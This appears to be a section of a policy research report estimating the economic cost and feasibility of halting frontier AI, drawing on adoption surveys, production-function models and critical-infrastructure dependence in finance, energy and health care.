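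The effect on the wider economy has been small so far. Econbrowser considers a lasting loss of about $3 trillion in share values. If annual consumption fell by 2.7 cents for each dollar lost, the total drop would be about $80 billion a year, or a quarter of a percent of GDP, which would slow growth but not reverse it. Macroeconomists surveyed on November 30 still expected growth to continue, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Their most common forecast was that the next recession would come in 2029 or later, with a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. The hyperscalers still plan to spend about $500 billion more than in 2026.

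This is weak evidence of what a halt would cost, because the market fell by only a fraction of what the crash scenarios assume and households take several quarters to adjust their spending. It is better evidence of how governments might react. By late November, people as high up as the White House were asking what a bust would do to the economy, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). If a market decline of about 5% gets that reaction, governments may avoid a halt even if it would cost far less than a recession.

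### Losing the services themselves

None of these figures includes what AI contributes to its users' work, which a shutdown would also take away. Furman leaves this contribution out deliberately, because any gain in productivity so far is small and debatable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds only small effects on productivity and reports that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

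A theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978 gives a simple way to estimate this loss. In an efficient economy, a small change in one sector's productivity changes GDP by

% change in GDP ≈ (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in the sector's productivity

Sales are the right weight for a sector's productivity changes, even though they include purchased inputs that GDP leaves out. A sector that becomes 1% more productive makes 1% more output from the same inputs, and that extra output is worth 1% of its sales. The ratio of AI revenue to GDP is therefore useful for estimating the loss from a halt.

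The two leading developers' revenue equals a little under 0.4% of US GDP, so 0.5% is a reasonable round figure for AI services. If those services became 10% less productive, GDP would fall by 0.05%. The theorem holds only for small changes, so it doesn't imply that a shutdown, treated as a 100% fall, would reduce GDP by 0.5%. As a useful input becomes scarce, each remaining unit becomes more valuable, so the sector's weight rises during the loss.

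David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi developed this point in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). They observe that Hulten's theorem gives electricity and Walmart about the same importance because their sales are of similar size. Yet losing all electricity would be far worse than losing Walmart, whose customers could shop elsewhere. They show that the effect of a large shock also depends on how easily producers can replace the missing input and move workers and capital to where they are needed.

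A standard production function makes the difference visible. Suppose the economy produces output *Y* from AI services *A* and everything else *L*, both set to 1 at the start:

*Y* = [*s* · *A*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *s*) · *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here *s* is AI's share of spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily other inputs can do AI's work. At σ = 2, for example, a 1% rise in the relative price of AI leads firms to use about 2% less of it relative to other inputs. Removing AI means setting *A* to zero. If σ is greater than 1, the first term disappears and output falls from 1 to

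*Y* = (1 − *s*)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With *s* = 0.5% and σ = 2, the exponent is 2, and output is 0.995² = 0.990, a loss of about 1%. With σ = 1.25, the exponent is 5 and the loss is about 2.5%.

| Elasticity σ | Loss if AI's share is 0.5% | Loss if AI's share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (perfect substitutes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 1.1 | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| 1.05 | 10.0% | 19.0% |
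| 1 or less | Total | Total |

Doubling AI's share roughly doubles the loss, while lowering the elasticity of substitution, σ, from 2 to 1.05 multiplies it by ten. The loss therefore depends more on how easily other inputs can replace AI than on AI's share, and it can't be estimated from revenue alone. The 0.5% from Hulten's theorem is the lowest possible loss in this model, reached only when substitutes are perfect.

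The bottom row can't describe the present economy, which worked without ChatGPT as recently as 2022. Given time to readjust, firms could presumably return to roughly what they did then, so the long-run elasticity must still be well above 1. It would be lower in the first weeks of a halt, because a company that has dismissed its translators or rebuilt its software around an AI model can't quickly reverse those changes. The long-run elasticity may also fall as older programs disappear and fewer people learn to do the work themselves. The cost of a shutdown could then rise steeply even if AI revenue stopped growing.

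Nobody regularly publishes an estimate of σ for AI. A single value would also hide the difference between a firm that uses a chatbot to polish emails and one that can't operate without AI. Many people use chatbots for free, so AI's share of spending understates what users would lose, although much of that loss wouldn't appear in GDP.

### Losses by kind of halt

A ban on large training runs would first reduce share prices and orders for new data centers. Based on Furman's reversal and Bloomberg's scenario, a plausible loss in the first year is 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points of growth. The outcome would depend on whether inference could fill the data centers that companies had planned for training. If it could, many projects would still be profitable, and the mild slowdown Redwood describes would be more likely than a crash. Scaling up Redwood's estimate for a 10% fall in AI investment suggests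 that even a complete stop would directly reduce GDP by only about 1%, before any effect from share prices. Developers would also save the cost of training their next models, which might reduce their shareholders' losses.

The larger loss from a training ban could be growth that never happens. Redwood expects AI to raise US productivity by about 1% a year for several years. Over five years that would add about 5% to output, which is more than the loss in any of the crash scenarios. Part of the gain would come anyway as more firms learned to use existing models, so a ban would prevent only the part that requires better ones. This loss would also be easier to bear politically than its size suggests, because it would mean fewer new jobs rather than layoffs.

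A ban on releases would probably push share prices down further, but it would not reduce current output. A shutdown would reduce output immediately. It would also leave AI data centers mostly idle, so the loans and leases that depend on them would start to fail. With σ at 2, the lost services would cost about 1% of GDP, and a crash at least as bad as Bloomberg's would bring the total to perhaps 2.5%. With σ at 1.1, the lost services alone would cost more than twice that total.

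## How widely do firms and civilian governments rely on AI?

About 25% of American businesses tell the Census Bureau that they use AI. Among customers of Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and processes bills, 57% pay for it. Executives' answers to another survey imply that 78% of American workers are at firms that use it. These figures can all be right because each counts something different, but none measures what users would lose if AI were shut down.

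### American firms and workers

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the official American series on AI use by businesses. The Bureau divides 1.2 million businesses into groups of 200,000 and surveys a different group every two weeks. About 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026).

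The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions". The old wording was meant to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The new wording includes them, and the rate jumped to about 17%.

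Figures from before and after that change are not comparable. No single conversion factor can correct for it, because the jump varied by sector, from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, according to Allen. A chart that runs from 3.7% in 2023 to 25% today therefore exaggerates the growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which reproduces the Census results, gives comparable figures of 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, still a rise of about two-fifths in eleven months.

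The second change came on October 19, 2026, when the Bureau, because of an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that the earlier name was AI, and giving new examples of use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether this would affect the answers. The first two rounds with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the national series has no obvious break. The rate for health care businesses fell by three points, but it had moved that much between earlier rounds. Two rounds are too few to rule out a small effect.

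Short dips in the series can also wrongly suggest that businesses are losing interest in AI. In September 2025 a chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use slipping from about 14% to 12% among companies with at least 250 employees. By October 2026, under the broader question, about 41% of companies that size reported using AI, up from about 30% in February.

Ramp's index measures AI adoption through payments instead of survey answers. It covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The adoption rate was 56.8% in October 2026 (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). Ramp is popular in Silicon Valley, so its customers lean toward technology, and many large enterprises use other card companies. The index also misses free tools and AI features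 inside other software (FRED Blog, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

Allen's figures for workers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals' use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). In November 2025, 41% of the workforce used it for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The 78% comes from the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of executives that weights each firm by its number of employees.

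| Series | Who is counted | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 25.0% (to November 1, 2026) |
| Ramp AI Index | US businesses that use Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI at work | 41% (November 2025) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, weighted by employees | AI use reported by an executive | 78% (November 2025) |
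| Eurostat | EU enterprises with at least 10 employees | At least one AI technology | 20.0% (2025) |

Allen thinks the largest source of disagreement between surveys is probably whether they count firms or workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Fewer than 1% have 250 or more, but these employ 56%. Large firms use AI more, so a survey that counts workers gets a higher rate than one that counts firms.

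However, weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's results for roughly the same months by employment. The rate rises from 18% to 32%, still 46 points short of the executives' 78%. Most of the gap must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still think only substantial use counts, while senior executives may feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency drive. Executives may also know more, as about a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI.

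The adoption rate among firms should also exceed the rate among workers, because a company of a thousand can count as an adopter if just one employee uses a chatbot. The surveys fit this pattern. In November 2025, 54% of the labor force worked at firms that used large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), while 41% used generative AI at work themselves.

### European firms

Each year Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes the share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees that use AI. That share was 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, and rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Rates vary widely by country; The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives 42% for Denmark and 5.2% for Romania.

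National results for 2026 are much higher. Germany's rate rose from 26% to 37% (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), and Finland's rose by 17 percentage points to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). Even in Latvia, where use is less common, the rate rose from 12.2% to 18.5% (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

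These figures don't show that German firms are ahead of American ones, because the difference more likely comes from the survey questions than from firm size. Leaving out businesses with fewer than ten employees would hardly change the American rate, which Willison's figures put at 23% for the smallest firms and 22% for those with 10 to 19 employees. American firms answer about the last two weeks, while the European surveys cover a range of technologies, some much older than ChatGPT. In Ireland, the most common use in 2025 was data mining, according to CSO's *Artificial Intelligence*, and a firm could keep doing that even if a government shut down every frontier model.

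A Eurobarometer poll found that 42% of small and mid-sized European companies use AI or "algorithmic management". According to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*, their use is limited and experimental.

### Civilian government

Governments more often count AI use cases than users. American federal agencies publish an annual inventory, which leaves out most military and intelligence uses. The 2024 edition first listed about 1,700 use cases, then about 2,100 after agencies sent in late entries and corrections, so better reporting alone raised the count by more than a fifth. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that use cases at eleven agencies nearly doubled from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

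Each use case counts once, so a chatbot that thousands of officials use daily has the same weight as an image classifier in one laboratory. The count doesn't show how many benefit claims or permits pass through a system, or whether staff could still process them by hand. It also doesn't show how many systems run on frontier models. About three-quarters of the 2024 entries at those eleven agencies did not involve generative AI, so a halt to frontier AI would probably leave most of these systems running.

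Both counts predate a large expansion of access. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced that agencies could get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for up to a year, and Google's Gemini for less. An agency-wide license gives every employee access to AI, but neither the license nor spending at such low prices shows whether employees use it.

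Such offers fit a pattern that economists expect where switching is costly. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, describe it as "invest then harvest", in which suppliers spend money to win customers and later profit from those who can't easily leave. The price an agency agrees to pay when its introductory offer ends is therefore a better sign of dependence than the number of licenses.

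Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. In a later trial, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, roughly 6% of a working day. But the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence in its own trial that the time saved had made it more productive. Losing access to Copilot at the end of the trial would have done only modest harm.

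### Adoption and dependence

A firm that starts using AI has adopted it, but the firm depends on AI only if switching to the best substitute would leave it worse off. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter and an insurer that has handed its claims to AI agents each count as one adopter. The bakery could write its own newsletter tomorrow, while the insurer might need months to hire and train staff. The adoption rate can also miss dependence, because a shop that uses no AI itself may rely on a payment company that does.

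Measures of how deeply organizations use AI would better show how much they depend on it. These include AI's share of working hours and spending, the tasks that no remaining employee could do without it, the time needed to switch suppliers, and contracts that tie data or workflows to one model. Hours and spending are the easiest to measure, and by those measures most firms so far appear to use AI lightly.

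Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives regularly use it themselves, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten report that AI has had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Executives' use is a poor guide to how many hours programmers spend using AI, but the productivity finding covers the whole firm.

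Spending is just as uneven. Kharazian reports that the median firm on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Among the top 1% of firms, the median is $10,200 per employee, more than the average American earns in a month. These firms are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and they account for 80% of the business revenue that Ramp tracks for OpenAI and Anthropic.

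This concentration could matter more politically than the adoption rate. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) cites the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organize more effectively than large ones because each member has more to gain from taking part. A few hundred companies that would lose a great deal in a shutdown may therefore resist it harder than a million companies that would each lose $16 worth of help per employee.

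Price cuts distort spending as a measure of how deeply firms rely on AI, though, just as they distort revenue. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for the same amount of AI input and output fell by 21% in one month. A firm that spends heavily on AI may also have a good substitute for it.

Another sign of how deeply firms rely on AI is whether it works without people. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reasons that if agents worked around the clock, AI use would be spread evenly over the week, with 14% on Sundays. Among Ramp's customers, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card payments. Employees therefore still seem to start and supervise most of the work. This is good evidence that firms are not fully automated, but weaker evidence that they don't depend on AI, since employees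 who work only on weekdays may still be unable to do their jobs without it.

Nobody has a good count of the tasks that no remaining employee could do without AI. The nearest evidence is on jobs. When the Census Bureau asked businesses between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment in the last six months, 95.7% of the answers indicated no change, and increases slightly outnumbered decreases. Most firms, then, have probably kept people who remember how to work without AI, but skills can fade without layoffs. Hila argues that delegating to AI can make sense for each person yet collectively lower everyone's standards of checking, and that this would be hard to reverse because anyone who keeps checking bears the burden alone. If so, firms could become more dependent on AI without ever deciding to.

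### One supplier, current models or further progress

A user may depend on a particular supplier, on what current models can do, or on models continuing to improve. Each kind of halt threatens a different one of these dependencies.

Burnat and Davidson explain how dependence on one supplier arises. A customer builds a model into its workflows, adapts the model to its own data, writes a library of prompts (instructions) for it and connects other software to it. All of this makes leaving expensive. In their mathematical model, a customer harmed by a faulty AI system can recover some fraction δ of its loss if it finds evidence of the fault. The cost of switching, *s*, weakens its bargaining position and reduces that fraction to

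δ / (1 + *s*)

With *s* = 1, the customer keeps half of its leverage, and with *s* = 9 it keeps only a tenth. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less reason to look for faults, so the supplier has less reason to prevent them. In the worked example, raising *s* from 1 to 9 increases the chance of harm from 27% to 37%. The example's inputs are invented, and real switching costs could be much lower or higher.

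Ramp's data suggest that many firms are not tied to one supplier. In October, 44.8% of its customers paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while only 56.8% paid for any AI at all. The overlap must therefore be at least

44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

so at least half of the firms that pay for AI pay both companies. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, also describes businesses moving back and forth as each company releases new models. Some of these firms may use the two for different jobs, however, with neither ready to take over from the other.

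Easy switching protects a customer if one supplier fails, raises its prices or loses its license, but not against a halt, which would remove every supplier's frontier models at once. The time needed to switch suppliers is therefore a good measure of lock-in but a poor guide to how much a halt would disrupt customers.

Firms probably depend on current models most in software development. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) describes a shift to AI agents that can take a written specification, plan the work, write the code, test it and use the results to decide what to do next. People set the goals and quality standards and check the outcome. Schieferdecker expects this shift to create new path dependencies, because as AI produces more software, whoever controls the means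 of producing it gains more power.

In a shutdown, programs written by AI would keep running unless they relied on an AI model to work. Repairing or extending them would be harder, because no employee had written the code. A firm with clear specifications and thorough tests could give this work to human programmers, though it would be slow and cost money, while a firm that had kept only the code might have to start again. The share of important software that a firm's own staff can still maintain would therefore be a better indicator of dependence than the share that AI wrote.

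Under a training ban, the agents would stay available and the repairs could go on as before. The ban would directly threaten only further progress, which users depend on only if they have made plans that would fail without it. For example, a company might have sold a product that depends on next year's model being more reliable, or stopped training junior staff because it expects AI to replace them. Adoption surveys don't cover such plans. The executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but some of that gain could come from existing models.

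Customers prefer the newest models. Kharazian reports that the leading developers' top models accounted for 69.5% of AI spending in October. Under a training ban, those models would gradually become outdated as laws, products and programming tools changed, but a ban only on training above a set amount of computing would still allow small updates.

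## How far do critical services depend on AI to operate?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health, such as power grids, water supply, hospitals and payment networks. If these could run only with frontier AI, shutting it down would do far more harm than AI's small share of spending suggests, and few governments would risk it. Most of the British financial firms that answered a detailed survey in 2026 use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), but hardly any let them make payments or trades. Most well-known uses of AI in electricity and health care also help staff and leave them in charge.

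The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) calls an AI service critical only if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations.

### Older machine learning and frontier models

Much of the AI in critical infrastructure is older than ChatGPT. Power companies forecast demand with models that learn from past consumption, the weather and the calendar. Banks check card payments for fraud with models that compare them with earlier payments. Each of these models does one job and needs little computing power, so an operator or an ordinary software supplier can run it without help from a frontier developer. Such models would keep running through a halt to frontier AI, even a full shutdown.

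DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) found that generative AI made up 56% of the systems British financial firms reported in 2026. The other 44% would probably survive a shutdown. Two years earlier, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI) accounted for 17% of reported uses. The categories and responding firms differ, but the exposed share has almost certainly grown.

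### A ladder of integration

How much losing AI would disrupt a service depends on what the AI does and whether people could take over. Five levels of dependence describe most of this variation.

| Level | What the AI does | Example in a power company | If the AI stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office use | Writes and searches documents | Finds a page in a repair manual | Staff work more slowly |
| Advice | Makes a recommendation to an operator | Suggests when to take a line out of service | The operator decides with less information |
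| Approval | Acts once a person agrees | Prepares a switching order | Staff prepare the order themselves |
| Action with fallback | Acts alone, but staff have tested running the service without it | Balances supply and demand, with regular manual drills | The service continues, perhaps at lower capacity |
| Action without fallback | Acts alone, and nobody has shown that the service can run without it | Does the same, after the trained staff have left | The service may stop |

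An emergency plan that nobody has tried belongs in the bottom row, because it may rely on staff or equipment that no longer exist.

Action without fallback matters most because losing the AI would do more than slow work down. In the production function used earlier to estimate the cost of a shutdown, σ is close to zero in this case, so losing even an inexpensive AI service can bring down a large amount of output. If the affected service provides power or payments, other sectors would lose them too. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the related argument that handing authority to AI does not by itself mean a permanent loss of control, because people may still have other options and institutions able to reverse the decision.

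This level of dependence is also the hardest to report. A company can tell a survey whether it uses AI, but it may not know whether it could operate without AI until it tries. Trying costs money and may disrupt the service. A company that discovers it has no fallback also has reasons not to disclose this, since doing so would worry its regulator and attract attackers. A service can also reach this level without any change in its software, because the people who knew the manual procedure retire.

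### Finance

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received responses from 196 firms. Of the 105 that answered the detailed questions, 80% had deployed AI agents. The responses about what the agents are allowed to do partly fit the ladder.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Level on the ladder |
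|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | Office use or advice |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | Approval, with some action alone |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | Action, fallback unknown |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | Action, fallback unknown |

A firm with several agents can appear in several rows. The most common agents help with office work and coding, where acting alone is seldom critical, so the 46% is less significant than it looks. No more than 9% of firms use agents, or plan to within a year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

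The 2% amounts to about two firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gave 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses rather than of firms, so the match isn't evidence that nothing has changed since then.

Firms in the survey also rated how important each AI system is to them. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16% in 2024. The number of highly material systems rose even though their share fell, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems, up from 35%, so the number of these systems that came from outside suppliers grew by more than half. Different firms answered in the two years, which could explain part of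 the growth.

Some of those outside suppliers are not frontier developers, since a bank can also buy a conventional fraud-detection model, and some systems built in-house still depend on frontier developers. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms describe a model they bought and then modified as their own, while others describe the same kind of model as third-party. Asking whether a system would still work if every frontier model went offline would show its dependence on frontier AI better than asking who supplied it.

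The Board, which coordinates financial regulators around the world, proposes indicators that measure dependence more directly than an adoption rate does. Regulators could judge criticality by keeping registers of critical AI services and looking for AI in banks' recovery plans. They could judge concentration by counting the critical services that rely on one supplier or on closely connected ones. They could judge substitutability, meaning how easily something else could do the same work, by estimating the cost and time of switching between AI services.

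Little of this data exists yet. The Board asked its members what they collect and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents gather AI data every year, and none do so more often. Only a few assess how critical an AI service is, and they usually rely on the firm's own opinion. The Board found little evidence that anyone studies substitutability in depth. Even complete data would not show how well a bank could operate with staff and older software during an AI shutdown, because the proposed measures of substitutability compare one AI service with another.

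The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025, provides a more systematic source by requiring financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). For services that support important functions, firms use a standard template to record how easily they could replace the supplier, whether they have an exit plan, and whether they could bring the service back in-house. The last answer is close to a measure of fallback, although it reflects the firm's judgment rather than a test.

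Supervisors used the registers to identify suppliers that the whole financial system relies on, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The first list has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg, but no specialist AI developer. Banks may still depend on frontier models, because cloud companies also sell access to them. A contract with Amazon, for example, may cover Claude.

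Specialist AI developers may soon come under direct supervision. Officials at a meeting in Paris on December 2 indicated that this was likely, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). If supervisors designate a frontier developer as critical, the designation will be a clearer sign of dependence than any current survey answer, because they will have based it on the contracts of thousands of firms. It would also give the developer an official document to cite against a shutdown.

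British regulators expect dependence to grow. In the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, its Financial Policy Committee expects risk to increase, possibly rapidly, as firms deploy more advanced AI, and asks for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. Of the firms surveyed, 40% now rate critical dependence on outside suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

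### Electricity, water and health care

In electricity, well-known uses of generative AI are low on the ladder. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California has installed a generative AI tool on site to search technical documents, which is office use. California's grid operator announced a pilot in 2025 of a tool that reads reports of planned outages and summarizes them for staff, which is at most advice. Without either tool, engineers would go back to searching by hand.

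Older kinds of machine learning are more involved in running the grid. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that sensors and AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing transmission lines worldwide. They calculate how much current a line can safely carry in the weather at the time, whereas operators would otherwise use a cautious fixed limit. An operator who lost the software could return to the fixed limit, but if customers had come to need the extra capacity, some would lose power at peak times. The indicator to track would be the share of peak load that the grid could carry under the fixed limits.

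The EU's AI Act may eventually provide a count of the AI systems used as safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water networks. The Act classifies these systems as high-risk, and providers will have to enter them in national registers once the relevant duties apply. The registers would be much more relevant than an adoption survey because they would leave out office use. However, they would still count frontier models together with small specialized ones, and they would also need to record the date of the last successful test of manual operation.

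The figures for health care are higher, but they measure how widely AI is used rather than how much care depends on it. The American Medical Association found that 66% of doctors used AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. Notes, billing codes and discharge instructions were among the most common uses, and only about one in eight doctors used AI to help with diagnosis. A hospital that lost its note-taking software would see fewer patients per day, but its doctors could still treat patients.

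The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices by mid-2025. Most of them analyze medical images for one narrow purpose and would keep working if frontier models were shut down. Like the inventory of federal use cases, the FDA's list doesn't show how heavily each product is used, and losing a frontier model that isn't on the list could badly affect a hospital. Waiting times on days when the software is down would be a better measure of dependence.

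### How to measure supplier concentration

When many critical services use the same supplier, one failure can stop them all. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

A single supplier with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, while a hundred equal suppliers give 100.

Suppose ten critical services buy AI tools from five vendors, two services each. Every vendor has 20%, so

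*H* = 5 × 20² = 2,000

Now suppose three of the five vendors have built their tools on the same developer's model, and the other two use a different developer each. At the level of the underlying model, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%:

*H* = 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400

The second figure is more than twice the first, although both calculations use the same contracts. A regulator who sees only the first layer of contracts would miss the difference. The layers beneath it are difficult to trace, and a group described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) is working on ways to make the hardware, cloud services, data and models behind AI systems more visible.

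Published figures allow a rough calculation for British finance. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. The index is lowest if the three are equal, at 26.3% each, so it must be at least

3 × 26.3² ≈ 2,080

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The three largest providers of AI models had a 44% share in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. The 2024 share implies an index of at least about 650. These figures count every relationship equally. A better index would include only critical services where AI acts alone and weight each one by the number of people it serves.

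High concentration among AI providers would add little to the disruption caused by a shutdown, and it might make one easier to organize. A government that wanted to keep AI running in hospitals while shutting down other uses could negotiate more easily with three companies than with fifty.

### How to test the fallback

The direct way to find out whether a service needs AI is to switch the AI off and see. In a useful drill, staff would run the service for a set time without any frontier model, including a backup from another developer. The operator would record how much of the normal work they completed, how many mistakes they made and how long they could have kept going. The unfinished work grows with time:

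backlog = (normal daily volume − daily volume without AI) × days

Suppose a bank's AI clears 10,000 alerts about suspicious payments a day and its staff could clear 4,000. After five days without the AI, 30,000 customers would be waiting. A two-hour drill would leave a backlog of only 500, which the bank might regard as a success, so the length of a drill matters as much as its result. A halt could last for years, which would give the bank time to hire and train more people, and a good drill would also help it estimate how many it needed.

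Real emergencies provide evidence of how much a service depends on automation, evidence that no company would create on purpose. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by driving to substations and closing the circuit breakers by hand. They could do this because the companies still had manual switches and people who knew how to use them. Companies with a more automated grid might have given up both to save money.

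Incident reports could turn such events into a regular indicator. DORA already requires financial firms to report major ICT failures, and *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes a third of them to outside suppliers. The reports could measure fallback if they also stated whether a frontier model was involved, whether staff took over, and what share of the service continued. The Financial Stability Board notes that authorities struggle to identify AI-related events in their general incident data.

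The number of incidents alone would be a poor measure of dependence on AI. If AI systems became more reliable, incidents would fall while dependence rose, because companies would see less reason to pay for a fallback they never use. Most failures also last only hours and affect one supplier, so they are a weak test of whether a company can work without AI.

### Would critical services make a halt infeasible?

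A training ban wouldn't require governments to switch off hospitals or payments, since operators could keep running the models they have. This largely answers the argument that a halt is out of reach because no government will shut down such infrastructure, but it assumes that the models stay available.

An operator that uses a model over the internet doesn't have a copy of it, and the developer can change or retire the model. techUK, a British trade body, has asked technology companies to be more open about such changes. A training ban would make retirement less likely, because a developer with no newer model to sell has little reason to retire its best one. But a ban could also bankrupt a developer that needs growth to meet its spending commitments. Governments would then need a way to keep that developer's models running, much as they keep a failed power supplier's customers connected.

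Operators that use open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid both problems because they can store a copy on their own computers. The Board's proposed indicators include the share of AI applications that run outside the firm's premises. A fall in that share would mean critical services were less exposed to a developer's collapse. In a shutdown, however, a government would have more trouble finding and turning off these copies.

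A better argument against a training ban is that operators need increasingly capable models to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Of the British firms surveyed, 57% rate the risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% expect it to be so within three years. If the ban held everywhere, attackers would also be limited to existing models, and defenders could keep improving the software around theirs. The operators would have a point if a hostile state kept training in secret, so the argument depends on how well governments can verify the ban.

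Critical services' dependence on AI could make a halt infeasible only if the halt included shutting down models already in use, and only for services where AI acts and there is no fallback. A government could exempt those services for a year or two while operators rebuilt manual procedures. Exemptions would work if an older, safer model could do the job. They would be much harder to justify if the models in use were catastrophically dangerous, because those models could still cause a catastrophe while running the exempted services.

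## Do military budgets and contracts show that armed forces are locked in?

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Claude from its systems in about seven months. Its contract with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million, well under a thousandth of the department's annual budget, yet one contractor had expected certifying the replacements to take more than a year. The size of the contract was a poor guide to how hard the removal would be. The removal is also weak evidence of how hard it would be for an army to give up AI altogether, because the department replaced Claude with competing AI systems.

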